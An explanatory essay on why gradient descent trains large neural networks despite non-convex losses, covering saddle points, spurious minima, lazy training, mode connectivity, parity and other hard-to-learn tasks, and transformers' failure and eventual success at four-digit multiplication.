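Researchers have worried about local minima since neural networks first came into practical use. The small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the networks' reputation for being finicky helped push researchers towards simpler methods with a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is not convex, and a network with more parameters would seem to have more places to get stuck.

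### A saddle point and a dead unit

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. To classify it, you need the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point.

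Take a network that multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, with one training example whose input and target are both 1. The squared loss is

L = (1 − w1·w2)²

The two components of the gradient are −2·w2·(1 − w1·w2) and −2·w1·(1 − w1·w2). At the origin both are zero and the loss is 1, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The Hessian at the origin has the rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), and its eigenvalues are +2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle. If both weights equal t, the loss is (1 − t²)², which falls to zero as t goes from 0 to 1, but if one is t and the other −t, the loss is (1 + t²)², which rises as t moves away from 0. The other critical points are the settings where w1·w2 = 1, and the loss there is zero, so this loss has no bad local minimum even though it is not convex.

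The saddle still slows training. With both weights starting at 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the loss begins at 0.9998 and is still 0.992 after ten steps, so anyone who gave up then would conclude that training was stuck. The loss falls to 0.75 after 20 steps and 0.007 after 30.

Training can also get permanently stuck. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common units, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the unit has a single weight and the only training input is a positive number. If the weight starts out negative, the unit outputs zero, and no small change to the weight alters that. The gradient is therefore zero, so training never changes the weight and the unit stays inactive. If the starting sign is random, this happens with probability 1/2.

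Suppose a network has m such units side by side, with independent random signs. Training fails to start only if all of them are inactive, which has probability 2^−m, or about one in 1,000 for ten units and one in 10^30 for a hundred. A single active unit with an outgoing weight is enough to express the answer to this one example. The other units make it more likely that at least one starts where the gradient can act on it.

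### Why high dimension makes bad minima rare

A similar calculation suggests why saddles should outnumber minima in large networks. If each direction at a critical point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, the chance that all N curved up, making the point a minimum, would be 2^−N. The curvatures of a real loss are not independent, however. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) relied instead on results from statistical physics about random error surfaces.

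On those surfaces, the Hessian's eigenvalues at a critical point follow a semicircular distribution whose position depends on the loss. At the global minimum, the whole distribution lies above zero. At higher losses it shifts left, so more directions lead down. A critical point with a loss far above the global minimum's is therefore almost certainly a saddle, and local minima have losses close to the lowest possible.

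Dauphin and colleagues checked this by training small networks with one hidden layer on shrunken images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To locate the critical points they used Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature and so can converge to saddles as well as minima. Critical points with higher loss had a larger share of directions leading down, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues did not follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero, so the surface around these points is nearly flat. Gradient descent near such a saddle moves the right way but in tiny steps, so a stalled run is weak evidence of a local minimum.

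Choromanska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They simplified a ReLU network until its loss had the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose spins are irregularly aligned. In large spin glasses, nearly all local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, because the number inside the band grows exponentially with size while the number outside shrinks exponentially. So a large network may well have more local minima than a small one, but nearly all of them are about equally good.

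In one experiment, 1,000 networks with between 25 and 500 hidden units were trained from random starting points on shrunken MNIST digits. The small networks sometimes ended in poor minima. As the number of hidden units rose, the final losses clustered more tightly.

The experiments support the claim better than the derivation does. To get the spin-glass form, Choromanska and colleagues had to assume, among other things, that the inputs along different paths through the network are independent, although many paths share the same input. They said their assumptions might be unrealistic. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) calls several of them undesirable and notes that more recent work no longer tries to derive an explicit link between networks and spin glasses.

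In the spin-glass model, reaching the global minimum takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues argued that this hardly matters, since the lowest training loss does not give the lowest loss on new data. Across their runs, the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. Their argument is weaker for a language model that sees most of its text only once. Its training loss is nearly the same as its loss on new text, so if it gets stuck at a higher training loss, it will also do worse on new text.

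### Small networks that do get trapped

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, in which Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network of the same form. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the approximation error is zero. They computed the loss over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a sample, so there was no estimation error. Any loss left after training was therefore optimisation error.

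For each combination of sizes they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts and counted the runs that ended in a spurious minimum, one that is not global:

| Units in the teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit | Student with two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
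| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |

With 20 units on each side, 94% of the runs were trapped in local minima, not just slowed near saddle points. At each stopping point, a computer verified that the gradient was almost zero, every eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive and the loss was well above zero. A Taylor expansion was then used to prove that an exact local minimum lay within a tiny distance of that point.

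In the smallest example of such a local minimum, five of the student's six units nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, and the other five each tilt slightly towards that unit to compensate. This solution is close to the right one, but any small correction increases the loss.

When the student and teacher networks grew together, larger networks got trapped in local minima more often. Having more units than the task required helped. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that, for several infinite families of these minima, adding one or two neurons creates directions in which the loss decreases, turning the minima into saddles.

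This distinction complicates the scaling hypothesis. Enlarging a network gives it spare capacity on a fixed task, but under the hypothesis, larger networks should learn regularities that smaller ones could not represent. Because nobody knows how many units those regularities require, nobody can tell how much of a frontier model's capacity is spare.

Blum and Rivest proved in the 1980s that training a neural network is NP-complete, as Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) recall in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. Unless P equals NP, no method, including gradient descent, can train every network on every dataset in a reasonable time. This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that text or photographs are among the hard datasets.

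### What the theorems for very wide networks prove

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start avoids the worst case and classifies every training example correctly if no two training inputs are identical and every layer is wide enough. Each layer must have more units than a certain polynomial in the number of training examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. The number of steps required is also polynomial.

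The proof works because a very wide network has so many units that shifting all of them slightly is enough to correct every prediction. Training can therefore stay close to its starting point, where the loss is almost convex, and any poor local minima further away don't affect it.

The required widths were enormous at first. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, mention conditions as high as the 24th power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10^72 units per layer, ignoring constants. Zou and Gu relaxed the condition, and Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, reduced it to a parameter count proportional to the number of examples. They also proved that this condition can't be weakened by more than a logarithmic factor.

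Even this mild version doesn't apply to the pretraining of language models. The theorems are about networks that can memorise their whole training set, which language models can't do because they have many training tokens for every parameter and each token is a separate prediction to fit.

The proofs have another price. If the weights hardly move from their starting values w0, the network h behaves like its straight-line approximation around that point:

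h(w) ≈ h(w0) + Dh(w0)·(w − w0)

Dh(w0) is the table of slopes at the start, and it stays fixed. Each hidden unit therefore keeps responding to the random pattern it responded to at first, and training only adjusts how the network combines these responses. The network barely learns new features, the patterns in the input that its units detect. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this regime lazy training. They also showed that multiplying a network's output by a large constant can produce it without great width, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data.

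To measure how much lazy training reduces accuracy, they trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10 both normally and lazily. The normal versions of VGG-11 and ResNet classified 89.7% and 91.0% of new images correctly. The lazy versions reached only 61.7% and 56.7%, worse than older methods that learn no features, the best of which reached 84.2%. Even on their own training images, the lazy networks reached only 61% and 55%. In theory they would have fitted those images eventually, but some directions of their loss were so flat that training hardly progressed along them. Part of the gap comes from the choice of network, since a lazy network that another team designed for the purpose reached 77.4%.

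Width doesn't have to make training lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that other ways of taking the width to infinity let the units move and can perform better. Chizat and colleagues found the same in a small test, in which a student network learned from a teacher with three units. When they divided the student's output by its number of units, its test error stayed close to zero as they made it wider, but when they divided by the square root of that number, training became lazy and the wider students did poorly.

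Chizat and Bach proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network can reach the global optimum without lazy training, provided its starting weights are diverse enough. But real networks are finite, and for those that learn features, the evidence that training avoids bad minima is still mainly experimental.

### How separate solutions connect

Some of those experiments measure the loss at weight settings between trained networks. In 2018, two groups found simple curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stayed low, and later experiments found straight ones. These results were unexpected because good solutions seemed likely to be isolated from each other. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same, and the average of the two settings usually performs worse than either. *From the Loss Landscape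 to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reviews this work on "mode connectivity" and extends it from pairs of solutions to whole regions.

Yunis trained a network for a while, made many copies of it, and trained each copy further on the same data in a different order. Random weighted averages of the finished copies' parameters almost always had a lower training loss than the copies themselves, provided the copies had separated late enough. That point was still early in training, often before the loss had halved. Random steps away from the copies almost always made the loss worse. The copies therefore enclosed a convex region of good solutions. In one experiment with more than 300 copies of a small image network, the region extended in as many dimensions as could be detected with that many copies.

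Solutions within a region differed. In the networks that didn't fit their training data perfectly, far fewer images were classified correctly by all the copies than by any single copy. Copies from different regions had even less in common. Measures of curvature didn't show when training entered a region, so the reason for the region's shape remains unclear, though Yunis suspects that the strongest directions in each weight matrix settle early.

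These networks were small, but the results suggest that a training run commits to a broad region early on and then meets few barriers inside it. That doesn't fit a loss landscape full of isolated local minima. If this also holds for large models, stopping at a bad point is less of a risk than entering a region whose solutions all share some weakness. Low loss along a path between two solutions can't rule this out, because both may have the same weakness.

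### Zero training loss and the choice of solution

A network at a global minimum of the training loss can still be useless on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to real images. Nothing about an image predicted its label, so a network could only memorise the pairs. Several standard networks did so with no training errors, taking only slightly longer than they took to learn the true labels. Their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Image networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels.

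When trained on the true labels, the same networks fit the training data just as well and also classify most new images correctly. Zero training loss therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything useful, even when the architecture and optimiser are the same.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account of generalisation fails for these networks. In that account, a model works on new data if it can express only fairly simple rules. A network restricted in this way would have failed to fit random labels, but these networks fitted them almost perfectly. Something other than limited capacity must therefore steer training towards useful solutions when they exist. Why larger networks often generalise better is part of the same puzzle.

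Yunis found that networks trained on true labels ended up with simpler weight matrices in their middle layers than networks trained on random labels. The random-label matrices had higher effective rank, which means that they spread their weight over more independent directions. This difference isn't visible in the loss, which is the same for both.

### A scaling curve that flattened

In *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026) found that larger networks stopped improving, and they mainly suspect the optimiser. They trained transformers to approximate the ground states, or lowest-energy states, of model magnets. The network takes an arrangement of up and down spins on a grid and returns a number that determines that arrangement's probability. Training lowers the energy of the state the network represents.

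This is a cleaner test than language modelling. The program draws its samples from the network itself, so the supply of data isn't a constraint, and the best possible score is known. Rende and colleagues measured error by the "V-score", which combines the energy with its variance and is exactly zero for the true ground state. If the curve flattens above zero, the cause can't be irreducible randomness in the data, as it may be in language modelling.

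For networks with two to eight layers, the V-score fell as a power law in computation, much as the loss of language models does. The exponent ranged from 1.29 for the easiest magnet to 0.40 for the hardest. The researchers then tried networks of up to 20 layers on one of the magnets, and the gains levelled off beyond about 12.

They considered three possible causes: limits of the architecture, too few samples, and the optimisation. The levelling-off persisted when they used 20,480 samples per step instead of 16,384. They concluded that the optimiser was probably the cause, since with very large networks it "may fail to find sufficiently good minima".

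This is a reasonable suspicion, but they ruled out only some of the other explanations. They increased the number of samples by only a quarter, and they did not report trying another optimiser or ruling out the architecture as the cause. They describe using one learning rate and one number of training steps for all runs. Porian and colleagues showed how much such fixed settings can distort a scaling curve for language models, so tuning the deeper networks better might restore the power law. The outcome also depended partly on chance. For each configuration, the researchers trained three networks from different random starts and discarded the worst, partly because some runs fail to converge to a competitive minimum.

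They got their lowest error on this magnet from a network that divided the grid into smaller patches and had the grid's symmetry built in. They extrapolated that the plain network would have needed about 40 layers to match it, far more than the depth at which it stopped improving.

### Whether local steps are blind to better solutions

According to one argument against scaling, which extends the old fear of local minima, gradient descent is greedy in the same way as biological evolution. It improves on what it has and can't accept a worse state now to reach a better one later, so it systematically misses global optima. Learning-rate schedules, normalisation and similar techniques compensate for this from outside the network. Its proponents predict that these techniques will fail as loss landscapes grow. On this view, larger models need 10 to 100 times more computation for small gains because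 the search is so poor, and the remedy is to build global search into the network.

The premise is nearly right. Each step uses only local information, although steps based on random batches sometimes go uphill. But the argument holds only if bad minima become a bigger obstacle as networks grow. Experiments by Choromanska and colleagues suggest the opposite, as do experiments by Safran and Shamir on networks with a few more units than they need. Deliberate exploration doesn't clearly help either. On a subset of MNIST, Choromanska and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent did at least as well as simulated annealing, which accepts some uphill moves to escape local minima.

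Smooth scaling curves show only that training works well enough, not that it is efficient, and they can't reveal a regularity that networks of every size miss. But showing that computation is wasted would require an estimate of the optimisation error in a large model, and therefore knowledge of the best loss the model could reach. The known scaling laws explain most of the large amount of computation needed for each gain by the size of the network and the amount of data, without assuming that networks get stuck in local minima. Global search is no obvious remedy either, because Blum and Rivest's result also applies to it.

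The argument's claim that success has depended on engineering is better supported. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe how image networks became deeper. AlexNet had five convolutional layers in 2012, and its successors had 19 and 22. Adding more layers then stopped working, because the gradient shrank towards zero or exploded as it passed through them. Networks of 152 layers became trainable only with residual links, connections that let a signal skip over layers. In that case, researchers had to change the design because enlarging the existing one was not enough.

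Vanishing gradients also differ from bad minima, where every direction leads up. When gradients vanish, training fails because the slope gives no usable direction. The same can happen in a well-designed network if the task provides almost no useful gradient. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

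## When training misses a solution that the network could hold

Parity is the standard example of a function that a small network can compute but gradient descent fails to find. The input is a random string of d bits, and the answer is +1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. The network has to learn this rule from many strings labelled with their answers.

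Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on this task with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is more than enough to compute any parity function. Training made less progress as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. Since a program can generate as many examples as training needs, the failure is almost entirely what Bottou and Bousquet call optimisation error.

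### How little the gradient reveals about parity

A network can't learn parity piece by piece, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. If 15 bits matter and a network computes the parity of 14 of them, it is right half the time, no more often than if it had ignored all 15.

The same fact limits the gradient. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½(p(x) − h(x))², where p is the network's output and h is the hidden parity function. Averaged over all inputs x, the gradient is

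average of p(x)·∇p(x) − average of h(x)·∇p(x)

where ∇p(x) lists how the output changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on which subset is the right one. It measures the correlation between h and ∇p, and ∇p is the same for every possible h. No two of the 2^d parity functions correlate with each other, so ∇p can't correlate strongly with many of them. The squared correlations over all 2^d functions add up to at most G², the average squared length of ∇p. For a randomly chosen target, the expected squared signal is therefore at most

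G² / 2^d

At 30 bits this is about one billionth of G². The signal is the square root of that, about 1/33,000 of G. A gradient estimated from a random batch also contains noise. Averaging that noise down to the size of the signal would take roughly a billion examples for a single step, and the number of examples doubles with each additional bit.

The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't avoid it. The gradient is almost the same whatever the right answer is, so following it can't lead to that answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that local minima and saddle points did not cause the failure.

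The bound alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on a list of individual examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that gradient descent itself could learn random parities efficiently from carefully designed starting weights. Formal proofs of failure need further assumptions, for example that the algorithm receives only approximate gradients.

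Ordinary algebra also solves the task quickly. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, each recording whether a particular bit belongs to the subset, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. Training therefore fails even though the data contain enough information to identify the subset.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The task is easier if only a few bits matter. Three relevant bits can be chosen from 50 in 19,600 ways, and six in 15,890,700. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. Every kind could learn the task perfectly within 100,000 steps, although for some settings only a fifth of the runs succeeded.

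Most of the loss curves looked like those of a network stuck in a bad minimum. The error stayed close to 50% for most of the run and then dropped rapidly to zero. The timing of the drop suggests that training was not wandering at random until it hit the right subset. A random search sometimes gets lucky early, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw none finish far ahead of the rest. Runs that shared their starting weights also took similar times, even when they saw different examples.

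A five-bit example shows what happens during the plateau. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the answer is the parity of bits 1 and 2, which is their product. A single ReLU unit starts with all five weights at 1, and its loss falls when its output agrees in sign with the answer. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient is −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three, so a step of gradient descent raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest. One unit can't compute the parity, so its error hardly changes, but the weights on the relevant bits are already larger than the others.

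This difference between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks quickly as the task grows. Barak and colleagues showed that in this simple setting, when k of n bits matter, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Leaving out constants, that is 2,500 examples for three relevant bits out of 50 and about 310 million for six. Each additional relevant bit multiplies the number of examples needed by about 50, so ten times more computation is not enough to handle one more bit.

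When Barak and colleagues widened a network on a task with three relevant bits out of 40, it learned the task faster, but only up to a certain width. In the dead ReLU example, each extra unit had its own chance of a good start, but here every unit has to amplify the same faint signal over many steps, and adding units doesn't speed that up much.

A better optimiser might not help much either. Gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs at least n^(ck) steps on any architecture, for some constant c, and the small networks came fairly close to that limit. The algebraic method is far faster, but only if the answers contain no errors. When Barak and colleagues wrote, researchers believed that if even a small share of the answers were wrong, every algorithm would need a number of steps that grows in this way. That weakens the proposal to build global search into the network, because nobody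 knew of a search that would do much better on noisy parities.

### Why partial answers make a task learnable

Two tasks can depend on the same few bits and still differ enormously in how long they take to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden bits among d, each bit again being +1 or −1:

staircase: z1 + z1·z2 + z1·z2·z3 + z1·z2·z3·z4

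single product: z1·z2·z3·z4

Networks of similar size can compute the staircase and the single product, and in principle a similar number of examples is enough to identify either one. But stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of d steps to learn the staircase and d³ to learn the single product, where d is the number of bits. With 100 bits, that is about 100 steps compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

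The staircase is easier because its first term correlates with z1. Once the network has found z1, the second term contains only one unknown bit, and the pattern repeats for each later term. In the single product, nothing correlates with the answer until the network has found all four bits.

Abbe and colleagues call the size of the largest unavoidable jump the "leap". It is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are put in the order that keeps this number smallest. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. Training time grows as d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1.

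In one experiment the target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each drop. During each plateau the network stayed near a saddle point until it had identified the next group of bits.

Training can take far fewer steps when the target includes a simpler part that the network can learn first. By the same formula, a product of six bits out of 100 takes about 10^10 steps, but only about 10^4 if the target also includes the product of the first three of those bits. The full theory is still a conjecture, though Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a somewhat simplified training process.

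Much human text seems to resemble a staircase, which favours the scaling hypothesis. In the sequence that Branwen describes, which starts with letter frequencies, each stage lowers the loss and prepares the network for the next. A skill that lowers the loss only when complete would be much harder to learn. Barak and colleagues left open how far language and programming contain subtasks like parity, and how often this problem limits large models depends on that.

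### The globality barrier for transformers

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure for transformers, the "globality degree". It is the smallest number of tokens whose positions you must examine, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs in the input, to predict the answer noticeably better than chance. For the parity of k bits in a string, it is k, as long as k is at most half the string's length.

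Their main test is to determine whether two points in a graph are connected. The graph has 2n points, joined either in one ring or in two separate rings of n points each. The input lists the edges in no particular order. In the single ring, the two points are n steps apart. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so nobody can do better than chance without examining at least n edges.

For transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the number of training steps grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed to learn rings of seven or more points in 100,000 steps, even with 512 new examples per step. But on random graphs with 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it was using the number of edges at each point as a shortcut, since points with many edges are more likely to be connected.

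Abbe, Bengio and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that this condition is necessary for a variant of the ring task, assuming random starting weights and gradients averaged over all inputs. Under those assumptions, enlarging the network and the training run by any fixed power of n is not enough to beat chance on the variant.

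An extension of the proof shows that the barrier remains when a model can write intermediate tokens before answering (a "scratchpad") but training judges only the final answer, not those tokens. The extension also assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't cover a model already trained on many worked solutions.

### The failure on four-digit multiplication

Parity and ring graphs are artificial tasks, but people expect a language model to be able to multiply. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied products of two four-digit numbers, such as 8331 × 5015. The models wrote the answer from right to left, as people do on paper.

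Call the digits of the two numbers a0 to a3 and b0 to b3, counted from the right. To find digit k of the answer, add all the products of digits whose positions sum to k, and then add the carry from the previous position:

running sum at k = (sum of ai × bj with i + j = k) + carry from k − 1

digit k = last digit of the running sum

carry from k = running sum ÷ 10, rounded down

For 8331 × 5015 the calculation runs as follows:

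| Position k | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Read from the bottom, the last column gives 41,779,965.

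Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads from scratch on 80,800 problems, each paired with its answer. An attention head is a unit that picks out earlier positions in the text and copies information from them. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It reached this level after 13 passes over the data and had not improved after 60. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, getting about 80% of digits and 1% of whole answers right.

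The loss for each digit shows that the models quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. They never learned the four digits in between.

The easy digits need little information. The units digit needs one product and the next digit needs three, counting those that affect it through the carry. The leftmost digit depends in principle on all 16 products, but the first digits of the two numbers are usually enough to determine it. The digits at positions 3 and 4 need 10 and 13 products respectively, and no small subset of them is enough.

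Taking only the last digit of the sum makes the task harder, because an error in a single product can change that digit completely. Parity is a similar but more extreme case. Here, a product of two random digits is even three times out of four, so a model that ignores one product can still predict better than chance whether the sum is odd or even.

### Two changes to training that worked

The same two-layer architecture got every test answer right when Bai and colleagues trained it using implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example included the written steps between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, these would be 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the running total of 408. After each pass over the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and answer remained and the model had to do the whole calculation internally.

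The method comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), which applied it to GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, using 808,000 examples for each length of number. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on problems and answers gave 29% accuracy for four-digit numbers and 1% for five-digit numbers.

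Deleting 16 tokens at a time instead of 8 gave worse results, as did failing to reset the optimiser's stored statistics after each deletion. That fits the idea of a leap, since each stage leaves the model only a small change to learn. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps, though it still scored over 70% when it wrote some of them down.

Bai and colleagues also found a fix that used no written steps. They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and added a loss term that penalised the readouts for failing to produce the running sum at each position. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards, learning position 5 last.

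To see what the successful models had learned, Bai and colleagues examined the model trained by removing steps. In its first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. In the second layer, when the model is about to write a digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the products it needs. For the digit at position 2, for example, they retrieve a2 × b0, a1 × b1 and a0 × b2, along with the products that determine the carry. The links from the answer to the stored products to the original digits form a tree.

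A linear formula could recover the running sum much more accurately from this model's internal activity than from the failed model's. Changing one digit of the problem also affected the answer digits it should affect, but in the failed model the middle digits did not respond properly to some of the earlier ones. The model trained with the auxiliary loss built a similar tree and also had one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

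### Whether the model was really trapped

The experiment shows that the failure was an optimisation error. The two-layer architecture can represent the solution, since it did so after a different kind of training. A shortage of examples wasn't the immediate problem either, because the failed model also got only about 1% of its own training examples right.

Bai and colleagues went further and concluded that the model was stuck in a local optimum, because the loss on the middle digits stopped falling even though those digits still produced gradients. The same thing can happen on a long plateau. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues, for example, showed no visible progress for most of training and then succeeded. Unlike Safran and Shamir, Bai and colleagues did not report checking the curvature at the stopping point. Sixty passes over the data without improvement make a slow escape less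 likely, but don't rule it out.

The evidence about scale is weaker still, because going from two layers to 12, with the same 80,800 examples, covers a narrow range. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an article about the study, nevertheless describes the model as trapped "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales". It also attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results, although a model with the same architecture later succeeded.

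Earlier results contradict the claim about size. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, trained a series of models called MathGLM on arithmetic. Deng and colleagues list these models' scores next to their own for comparison, all without written steps at the time of answering:

| Model and training | Parameters | Four-digit products | Five-digit products |
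|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answers only | 117 million | 29% | 1% |
| MathGLM | 100 million | 80% | 56% |
| MathGLM | 500 million | 90% | 60% |
| MathGLM | 2 billion | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 117 million | 100% | 95% |

Within the MathGLM series, larger models clearly did better, and the largest reached 95% without the auxiliary loss or gradual removal of steps. Bai and colleagues cite that model as evidence that scale doesn't help, because it levelled off at 95%, but this is still far above 1%.

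Data may matter even more than size. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Math is hard*, MathGLM was trained on 50 million records, over 600 times as many as in Bai's study, though they covered many kinds of arithmetic. The larger training set could explain why the smallest MathGLM far outperformed a GPT-2 of similar size, but the models also differed in other ways. Marcus disagreed with the claim in the MathGLM paper's title, arguing that a calculator that is sometimes wrong has not mastered multiplication. His objection is fair if the question is whether the model has the general algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model is stuck.

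In the last two rows of the table, a model with 117 million parameters that was trained on the intermediate steps beat a model that had 17 times as many parameters and far more examples but wasn't shown the steps. Scaling up improved results steadily, but it was less efficient than intermediate supervision.

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that each digit depends on many distant parts of the input. Zichao Wei disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026). Wei places the products of all pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for a single step from numbers of two to six bits, and repeating that rule gave the right answer in every test up to 4,096 bits.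 Several other architectures, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on longer numbers.

Wei's result shows that the difficulty comes partly from how people present the task and which network they use. But the grid already contained the products of the digits, and training supplied the correct answer to every step, which is more help than either of Bai's cures gave. The result therefore does not show that the network discovered multiplication. Wei also describes work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised a standard transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by using greater depth, reversed answers, balanced data and a progression from short numbers to long ones. So several changes to training can cure the failure, and greater depth can be part of the cure.

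Current frontier models can easily calculate such products because they write out the steps before answering or call a calculator or a short program. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the older model GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right when it answered directly and 77% when it wrote out its work. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained a small model to use written steps and an external tool on numbers of up to 20 digits, and the model then multiplied numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Bai and colleagues studied what a network can learn to compute without writing anything down, so these successes don't refute their work. They do mean that the stall is not a limit on what a whole AI system can do.

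### Why supervising the steps works

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this effect in an experiment where each example was a set of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to tell whether the number of lines sloping in a given direction was odd or even. When trained only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also trained the part that handles single images to tell up from down, the network succeeded within 2,500 steps. An earlier team had attributed a similar failure to local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the gradients and found that, without the extra supervision, noise overwhelmed the useful signal when there were three or more images.

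For parity itself, the cure is to have the model write down the running product of the relevant bits:

y1 = x1, y2 = y1·x2, y3 = y2·x3, and so on

Each new value depends on two earlier tokens, so the globality degree falls from k to 2. With 30 bits there are over a billion possible subsets, but fewer than 1,800 pairs of tokens that could determine the next value. Each step separately provides a usable training signal, and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that transformers then learn parity easily. On the ring task, a scratchpad that traces the path from point to point lowers the globality degree to 3, and transformers learn that task too.

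The auxiliary loss does something similar for multiplication. Knowing only some parts of a sum barely helps predict its last digit, but each known part helps predict the full running sum. Four products contribute to position 3, and a readout that accounts for only one of them removes about a quarter of the variation they cause. The loss therefore falls a little each time the network finds another product, as it does on a staircase. The auxiliary loss changes the loss landscape without changing what the network can represent.

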